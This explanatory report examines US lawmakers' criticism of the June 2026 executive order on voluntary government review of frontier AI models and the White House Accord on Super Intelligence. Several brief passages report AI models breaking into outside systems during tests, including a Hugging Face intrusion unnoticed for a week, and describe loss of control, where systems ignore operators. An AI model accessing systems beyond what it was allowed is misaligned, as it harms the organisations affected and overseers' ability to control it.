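# Lawmakers' criticism of light US federal regulation of frontier AI models

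## What is the dispute about, and who are the critics?

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to let the federal government examine them before release, though developers may decline. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said in a statement from his office, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, that the order "falls short of providing a credible framework" for managing the risks and fits a pattern of "creating a wild west environment for AI development".

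The administration regards light regulation as a strength. In its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House attributes the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also acknowledges that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations". Officially, then, the dispute is less about whether risks exist than about whether a company should be free to refuse an examination.

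### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains a single very large model on a vast body of text and code, and that model can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have to define the term by something they can measure, and they have chosen different measures. Under the June order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on classified tests of its cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies.

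Two days after the order, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, which is bill text published for comment before formal introduction. Their draft sets its scope by company instead. Its binding duties apply to developers that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A revenue test misses small companies with dangerous models, just as a cyber test misses models whose danger is biological.

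Much of AI policy concerns harms from the everyday use of ordinary systems, such as deepfakes, scams or biased decisions on housing and jobs. Lawmakers single out frontier models because of the much larger harms they might make possible. The Obernolte–Trahan draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, where a model helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight.

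The cyber worry is the most immediate, since a model that finds software flaws is as useful to intruders as to the engineers who have to fix them. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, named it alongside "the potential to create novel bioweapons" in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). The third worry, which specialists call loss of control, is that an AI system will act in ways its operators did not intend and fail to stop when they want it to. An example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI did not notice for roughly a week, as ten House members complained in a letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

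### Statutes, rules, orders and pledges

How much weight Beyer's complaint carries depends on what an executive order can do.

The strongest instrument is a statute. A bill becomes one when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. A statute can bind private companies and impose penalties (the Obernolte–Trahan draft includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day). Only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down.

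A federal agency can also write rules that bind companies, but only within the powers a statute gives it. Beyer has proposed this route himself, in a bill introduced with Reps. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The bill would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that polices unfair business practices, to set transparency requirements for large AI models. FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* that the FTC would enforce them under its existing authority over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A later administration can rewrite an agency's rule, but the agency normally has to publish the proposed change, take comments and defend the result in court.

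An executive order needs only the president's signature. It directs the executive branch, and its requirements have the force of law only where they rest on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. A later president can generally revoke an order just as easily, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power, the same report adds. A president can therefore sometimes compel a company without new legislation, if Congress has already delegated the necessary power, as it has with export controls. In June, the same month as Trump's order, the administration used those controls to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to remove public access to its Mythos technology, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By contrast, a clause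 in the order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A pledge binds only the company that makes it, and the company can withdraw it. Breaking a public pledge may damage the company's reputation or, in some circumstances, lead to a claim that it deceived customers, but no regulator can enforce the pledge as if it were law.

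Part of the objection to the June order is therefore to its form, and this criticism also comes from outside Congress. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained on the day of the signing that presidents had repeatedly built and torn down the guardrails for frontier models "simply by the stroke of a pen".

### Federal policy since 2023

The sequence of events supports that complaint.

- July 2023: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would put their models through security testing before release.
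- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) of AI. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a statute from 1950, to make developers of the largest new models report their safety tests to the government.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, still held this against him 16 months later, in the Office of Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026).
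- 3 June 2025: the Commerce Department took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) recalls.
- 23 July 2025: the White House released its AI Action Plan, which the Commerce Department, in *Artificial Intelligence*, sums up as a roadmap for winning a race to global dominance.
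- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an order threatening states with lawsuits and funding cuts over their AI laws. A National AI Policy Framework followed, and opponents in Congress faulted it, in a statement on Capitol Releases, for lacking "clear, enforceable guardrails".
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the June order.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors.
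- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

None of these is a statute on frontier models. MeriTalk reported that when Beyer reviewed earlier in 2026 what Congress had achieved on AI since 2024, he could name one law, the Take It Down Act. That act deals with intimate images, real or AI-made, published without consent.

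Much of the federal apparatus rests on executive discretion, as the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute shows. The Commerce Department launched the institute during Biden's term, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The office was renamed again after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. NIST's page now lists it as the Center for Advancing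 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The office's mandate has changed less than its name. Lutnick's 2025 statement and NIST's current page list nearly identical tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical-weapon risks. Congress has never authorised the office, as FedScoop noted in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would do so, with $100 million a year for three years.

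### Caucus, committee, task force and commission

Beyer's office headed his statement with his title as co-chair of the AI Caucus, but this does not mean that a body of Congress condemned the order. A congressional caucus of this sort is an informal group of members who share an interest. Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, counted 820 informal groups across both chambers in 2021–22. A registered caucus has no legal identity, office space or outside funding. Its members can hold briefings, plan legislative strategy and draft bills, but the caucus itself cannot introduce or pass legislation.

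The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus says its purpose is to inform policymakers about the effects of AI. Its four chairs are Democrats Beyer and Doris Matsui (California) and Republicans Obernolte and Michael McCaul (Texas). The official register, the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), lists the same four. The chairs disagree on regulation, so Beyer's view of the June order is his own and not the caucus's. Obernolte's draft would suspend state laws on how developers build AI models for three years. Beyer has called it "irresponsible not to let the states try" while Congress has nothing real in place.

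Standing committees hold formal power over bills, and each decides which bills on its subjects get a hearing and a vote. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules for the largest models, now a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

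Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the bipartisan House Task Force on AI, a temporary advisory body, in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Obernolte chaired it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair, and Beyer was a member, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). It met 25 times that year and produced more than 80 recommendations, which Obernolte described as a "checklist for future congresses" at an event covered in the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025). In June 2025 Beyer said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) that members of both parties were encouraging Johnson to create a successor. By December Jeffries was accusing Republicans of abandoning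 the effort.

He made that accusation while announcing a replacement of his own, in *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2025). The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy dates from 9 December 2025. Its co-chairs are Lieu, Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, are ex officio co-chairs. The commission is open to all House Democrats but no Republicans, which is easy to miss because its co-chairs often leave "Democratic" out of the name.

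### Who the critics are

Beyer is an unusual critic because he is studying the technology, for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University. He calls himself an "AI optimist" and guesses that about 25 members of the House follow AI policy seriously. He had already used the "Wild West" image against the order on state laws in December 2025, in the Office of Don Beyer's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025).

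Other Democrats were milder about the June order. Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed voluntary testing, which he had backed for years, and was angry mostly about the time lost since Biden's order was revoked. Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want far more. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

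Republicans have criticized the companies and Congress's inaction more than the president. Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri is leading an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Three House Republicans, including Obernolte, signed Beyer's September letter about such incidents, which urged the House to take up oversight legislation immediately. The same week, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat.

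These members want binding rules but disagree on which ones. On the day Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Commission's three co-chairs opposed it, writing in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

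## What do the June order and the Accord ask of developers?

The June order, Executive Order 14409, fills three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only one of its five sections deals with how frontier models reach their users. Much of the rest concerns defending computer networks. The order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal systems, 30 days to issue binding directives to other agencies. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and it directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

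Section 3, on frontier models, is part of the same effort. It seems intended to give officials and a few selected organisations first access to a model that finds software flaws, so that they can repair their systems before intruders get the same tool.

### The review, step by step

Section 3 puts three cabinet members in charge: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the tests and design the scheme. They also had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (acting through NIST). The text does not mention CAISI, NIST's own office for testing models.

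For a developer that takes part, the review would run roughly as follows.

1. While a model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Agencies measure the model's cyber skills against a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers score. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the science adviser.
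3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its intellectual property and limit how officials may use and disclose what they see.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners and, when it likes, to everyone else.

Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can leave at any of these steps or never begin.

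Agencies can hardly score a model without running it, but the order's clause on access applies only to models that the NSA has already designated. Presumably the developer hands over the model, or at least some test results, when it first asks. The order leaves such details to the framework that the agencies were to write.

The June order also leaves its central definition to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model. Because the tests are classified, a developer can't tell whether it has built one without asking, and nothing obliges it to ask. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

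The same explainer lists three ways dangerous models could escape review: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid argued in *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* that broad criteria would swamp agencies that have already lost staff to budget cuts, and that they would then evaluate nothing properly. The order provides no new money. The Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget request, according to the Congressional Research Service.

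Taking part also has drawbacks for developers. They may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave. The agencies would hold sensitive details about several companies' best models in federal computer systems, making those systems a more attractive target.

### When the 30 days end

News reports have mostly counted the 30 days back from a model's release, without specifying who would receive the model at that point. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes access "up to 30 days before releasing them". The Strategist's *Not regulation. Not even oversight. Trump’s AI order won’t be enough* (2026), from an Australian defence think tank, describes companies sharing models for up to 30 days before releasing them "more widely". Most readers would take either phrase to mean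 the public launch.

In the order's own wording, though, the period of access is the time before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" means that the government counts as a trusted partner. The government therefore gets access first, then the other partners, then the public, and the 30 days end when the partners' access begins. The Congressional Research Service reads the passage the same way.

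Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's window could open on 1 September and would run until 1 October. Many reports suggest that the 30 days run back from the public launch, which would put the window in October, when the banks and power companies would already have the model.

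In other respects, the order gives testers less than the 30-day figure implies. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days of access also complies. The period is counted back from the developer's planned release to partners, and the order does not require the developer to delay that release if the testers have not finished. If a developer skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public, the order sets no end point for the period.

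There is also no provision for access after release. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for the agency to have access to major new models both before and after their public release. Later access matters because users keep discovering what a model can do and developers change their models. However, those agreements did not cover other frontier developers or make the testing transparent to the public.

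### How developers and officials choose the partners

Early access under the order is meant to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help certain organisations obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations include government agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

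Beyond that, it sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on their number. The developer and the government are to "collaborate" on the selection, but the text does not specify who decides when they disagree. Being selected is valuable because a bank that receives a powerful model early can find its own weaknesses before an attacker does, while its competitors may have to wait. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy complained that officials were already approving organisations for access without publishing how they selected them.

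Three days after the June order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Officials are therefore examining models that their colleagues hope to use. This could give them more expertise and a stronger reason to look closely, but it could also make them reluctant to delay a useful model.

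### What follows a bad result

The June order sets up no process for handling a dangerous ability found in a new model. If testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, they could share the assessment with the developer, which might then add safeguards or postpone the release, but they could not use section 3 to order a delay. The order does set up a process for software flaws, such as one that a model finds in a bank's software. The clearinghouse is to confirm these flaws and coordinate repairs.

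The clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing applies only to "this section", though developers could easily read it as a promise that the government will never block a release. It stops officials from using section 3 to require licenses but leaves all other legal powers unchanged. Another clause expressly preserves the authority that existing law gives federal agencies. The export controls that the administration used against Anthropic in the same month do not depend on section 3, so the licensing clause does not affect them.

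The order also includes a provision, standard in executive orders, that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order over unfair treatment in the review, nor can a citizen sue under it because officials failed to examine a model.

### The signing that Trump called off

Officials had argued about the order for months, and The Strategist described the final stage as a "bruising tussle" inside the administration. CBS News reported that Trump said he called off a first signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

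The version he signed in June gives the government few ways to do that. Developers decide whether to take part, the review has a maximum length but no minimum, and the licensing clause prevents officials from interpreting the review as a permit system. Many commentators still called the order a reversal for an administration that had opposed regulation, while The Strategist warned against mistaking it for regulation. Both descriptions are fair, because the administration had accepted that officials should look at some models before release but did not require developers to submit them.

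### The unpublished framework

The order leaves much of the detail to the voluntary framework. The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework. A day later, Axios reported that the public would not see it.

The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, and TecnoAndroid reports that the framework itself is not classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that officials had no plans to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The White House also argued that tests related to national security may involve classified information.

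The scheme keeps secret nearly everything an outsider would need to judge it. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, lists as secret the companies involved, the criteria for evaluating models, the identity of the trusted partners and the reasoning behind any result. Neither the administration nor the developers have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public learns about participation mainly from companies that choose to talk. In early September, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive".

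Some of the secrecy is easy to justify, because a published list of test tasks would help developers train for the test, and the results might show attackers what to try. De Mooy, one of the critics, concedes that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She objects that governments have long kept their methods secret while publishing the rules. Export controls on encryption, for example, use a public threshold for key length, so exporters can tell whether the rules apply to their products without seeing how officials assess them. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or a list of capabilities, followed by classified testing.

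Such a screen would be cruder than the NSA's benchmark, and some developers might try to stay just below it. But companies would know when to come forward, and Congress would have something to check. Publishing a general threshold, or the terms on which companies take part, would probably not help an attacker.

The article in Homeland Security News Wire argues instead from the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give people a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe. A second opinion that nobody can read does not reassure them. Secrecy also means that critics may suspect favouritism if a model passes, the developer's supporters may suspect a political grudge if the government holds it back, and an honest reviewer would have no way to answer either charge.

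Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that describes itself as bipartisan, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Protect Democracy wanted the unclassified material by 30 September, including the framework's text, the terms and names of the participants, and the rules for granting or refusing access to frontier models. It also asked the judge to bar the agencies from withholding unclassified records.

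The government may have grounds to refuse part of that last request. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some unclassified records, including trade secrets and some internal deliberations. The companies' technical details would probably qualify, but the case for withholding the finished terms of a government programme looks weaker.

The first records, totaling 132 pages, arrived within two weeks, and Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry. Officials had blacked out nearly all of the text. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages disclosed little beyond the unsurprising involvement of two officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead counsel in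 the case, told Marcus that Protect Democracy would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases very soon.

El-Mallawany also called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The released pages do not show whether either has happened, and they contain no evidence about whether the tests are any good.

Only slightly more is known about the clearinghouse. In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, which works with industry to report software flaws and appears to be the clearinghouse the order called for. TecnoAndroid noted that the government had not named its partners, published its contracts or explained its legal basis.

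### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September with Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord is therefore about how a company supervises itself, rather than about letting the government examine a model, as the June order is.

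The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the Accord's wording. The Accord opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

The Accord starts with the company's internal controls, which should monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, while the June order covers only cyber capability. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, whereas the order's review is tied to a planned release. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

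The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The signatories had a recent reason to include this. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. The word "unintended" leaves room for security work in which a company has a model attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is perhaps the most concrete promise in the Accord, since whether a model has broken into a system is a matter of fact. Outsiders may still have trouble checking it, because some of the affected organisations never noticed the intrusions, according to PYMNTS.

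Next, the company should "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the intended result as a feedback loop, in which the company monitors its model, tests its safeguards and repairs what fails. How much this achieves will depend on the authority each company gives the team. The Accord would allow a team that can stop a training run, but also one that can only write to the head of research.

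An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This assesses the company's controls rather than the safety of the model, so a company with modest safeguards that worked as designed could pass even if stronger ones would have caught a serious danger. Business Standard pointed out that the Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no set method of testing. In practice, each company therefore chooses its own auditor and method, and it need not publish what the auditor finds.

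Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement. It receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and must make sure the company deals with the problems they find. This lets a safety team's warning reach people who do not run the product schedule. But directors still owe their duties to the company, and the Accord gives no comparable role to government officials or to others who might be harmed.

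The Accord mentions neither a slower pace of development nor embedded evaluators, both of which the industry had discussed earlier in September. Amodei had called for slowing the development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for legal requirements on transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Altman had agreed to the embedded evaluators. Marcus criticised the omissions in remarks quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but sets no date or condition for doing so.

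### "Believe", "should" and "will"

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin tests whether the Accord is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The law sets the same requirements for conditions imposed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign investments for national security risks and can make the companies accept conditions. Martin is a former deputy director of CFIUS and used to negotiate agreements between companies and the federal government.

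Martin first criticizes the wording. The signatories declare that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way.

The Accord's main clause states an opinion, which is weaker than a promise or a requirement with a deadline. The part on auditors could be written in any of these three ways. "We believe each company should work with an outside auditor" is an opinion, and a company that never hires one has not contradicted it. "Each company will work with an outside auditor" is a promise, which a company breaks if it never hires one, but with no deadline the company can always say it still plans to. "Each company will hire an outside auditor by 1 March and send the first report to the Commerce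 Department by 1 September" gives officials specific dates on which to check compliance.

By Martin's reading, "will" appears only near the end, where the companies commit to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". If he is right, the firmest promise in the document may also be the one the companies most wanted to make. Competitors who agree on standards risk violating antitrust law, which bars collusion, and Amodei had asked the government to waive those restrictions for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such cooperation, but he regards this as unclear.

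The closing sentence complicates his argument. It repeats that the controls and audits are critical, then adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Zuckerberg treated this as a pledge, writing that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing robust internal controls". A company that ignored the four layers could not fairly claim that it had only recommended them.

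The Accord does contain a commitment, but it is weak mainly because it specifies so little. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, observed that the document does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" and offers no way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the companies can define safety on their own terms. Even if every "should" were changed to "will", each company would still decide which internal controls count as robust.

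The pledges that companies gave the Biden administration were also voluntary and did not make companies answerable to a regulator, but they were clearer than the Accord about which models they covered and for how long. In the first item of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies "commit to" having people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of flaws. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than the company's current best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Martin likewise finds the Accord less detailed than its predecessor.

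The Accord does best on the effectiveness part of Martin's test, where he himself sees promising ideas. Several layers of checking are more likely to catch a failure than one. But he doubts that these ideas will change much in practice, because under the Accord a company still earns more by improving its model than by making it safer. An outside auditor is a good choice for verification, but the public and the government may never see the report. The company's own board is responsible for monitoring. The Accord has no penalties for enforcement, which Trump in effect acknowledged by describing it as "morally binding".

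Unlike the Accord, the June order offers developers an examination by government testers with classified knowledge of how attackers work. It is no more enforceable than the Accord, because a developer can refuse the examination or release the model whatever the testers conclude.

The comparison with CFIUS has a limit. Companies accept CFIUS's conditions because they want a deal to go through and the president can block it. A developer needs no federal approval to release a model, so officials had no approval to offer in exchange for stricter terms. Better drafting alone could not have produced an agreement that met the CFIUS standard. The government would also have needed power over releases, which section 3 disclaims, or a statute with penalties.

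### The two instruments side by side

The table sets out what each text requires. It leaves aside any pressure that officials apply outside the texts.

| | June order | Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The developer chooses to take part, and the NSA director finds that the model exceeds a classified threshold for cyber capability | A company trains and deploys "frontier models", with no measurable threshold |
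| **Duty** | None. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and may help to choose those partners | A stated commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee; also regular meetings on standards |
| **Deadline** | 1 August 2026 for agencies to finish the benchmark and the framework; none for developers | No date in the text |
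| **Penalty** | None for declining, or for releasing a model against the testers' advice | None |
| **Publication** | No duty to publish results or disclose participation. The benchmark is classified, and the White House chose not to publish the framework | The Accord is public, but companies need not publish audit results |

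## What do the critics in Congress say is wrong?

Beyer responded to the June order on the day Trump signed it, two months before the voluntary framework. His office published a seven-sentence statement that makes several complaints. Most concern what the order requires or leaves out, so readers can check them against its text. The "wild west" charge is harder to check because it concerns the administration's wider record.

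### Beyer's complaints about the text

Beyer's most serious complaint is that companies may still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He is right. Section 3 imposes no duty on developers, and its licensing clause stops officials from interpreting it as if it did, so Beyer understated the point when he called the approach "largely voluntary". The order's binding instructions apply to federal agencies. OpenAI chose to submit Astra, but that doesn't refute Beyer's complaint, which is about what the order permits.

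Beyer also called the approach "classified", which was an exaggeration on 2 June. The White House used that word only for the process of testing a model's cyber skills, not for the framework under which developers give access. This matters because officials can publish an unclassified framework without having to declassify it first. In August the White House withheld the framework anyway, which made the scheme about as closed as Beyer had said, though "secret" would have been the more accurate word.

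Beyer concluded that this combination is "simply not sufficient". Whether that judgement is right depends on what the review is for. If the aim is to let banks and power companies repair their systems early, a scheme that most leading developers join could achieve much of it, but it would do nothing about a developer that stays out.

Beyer also objects that the order creates ways to discover risks but "fails to define procedures for responding to them". The order does lack such procedures for dangerous models, but the Treasury's clearinghouse is supposed to handle software flaws. Beyer probably meant models, since the rest of his statement is about them.

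Section 3 of the order gives the agencies no power to delay a release. They may have written a response procedure into the framework, though outsiders can't tell. Any such procedure could only be a way of persuading the developer.

The complaint about money is more debatable. Beyer warned that the order "opens the door" to redirecting existing grants toward AI vulnerability work "without clear safeguards or accountability". The relevant clause gives the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, 30 days to determine whether any grant programmes have "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing AI tools that detect software flaws. The clause does not itself move any money. A general clause also limits the whole order to existing law and the funds Congress has provided, so officials could not simply take all the money from a programme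 Congress created for another purpose.

Still, Beyer claimed only that the order opens a door, and it does. The clause sets no criteria for choosing among applicants and does not require OMB to publish a list of the programmes it finds. Because the order provides no new money, any grant for this work would use funds that other applicants might have received.

### The "wild west" charge

Beyer ended by calling the order part of a "broader pattern of creating a wild west environment for AI development". That judgement covers nearly a year and a half of policy, so the text of one order is not enough to confirm or refute it.

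When Trump signed the order against state AI laws in December 2025, Don Beyer said in a statement that Congress had been slow to respond and that states were "wisely taking the lead". Blocking their laws would therefore leave companies with few rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also objected to the sequence. Its paper *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* notes that the order created a task force solely to challenge state laws, and took steps to withhold broadband money from some states, well before a durable federal framework was in place.

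The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interpreted the revocation of Biden's order as a signal that the administration wanted lighter regulation. The revocation fits Beyer's account, in which the administration first removed the federal requirements, then targeted the state ones, and finally offered a review that companies could decline.

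There is also evidence against the critics' view. In the White House's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump said his administration must work with Congress to secure a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would still be a standard, though a light one. Lawyers who advise companies also saw the June order as a move toward oversight. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI.

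Another firm, Crowell & Moring, went further, claiming in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* that the June order "exceeds any prior federal intervention in the AI industry". That is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory. Arnold & Porter's version is easier to accept because it compares the order only with what Trump's administration had done before.

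Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made a different criticism eleven days before the signing. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) complained of the administration's "whiplash-inducing approach". It had proposed to penalise states without offering a federal substitute, then suggested a vetting scheme that would prohibit the release of unsafe models, then quickly backtracked. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers and the NSA was installing it on classified networks.

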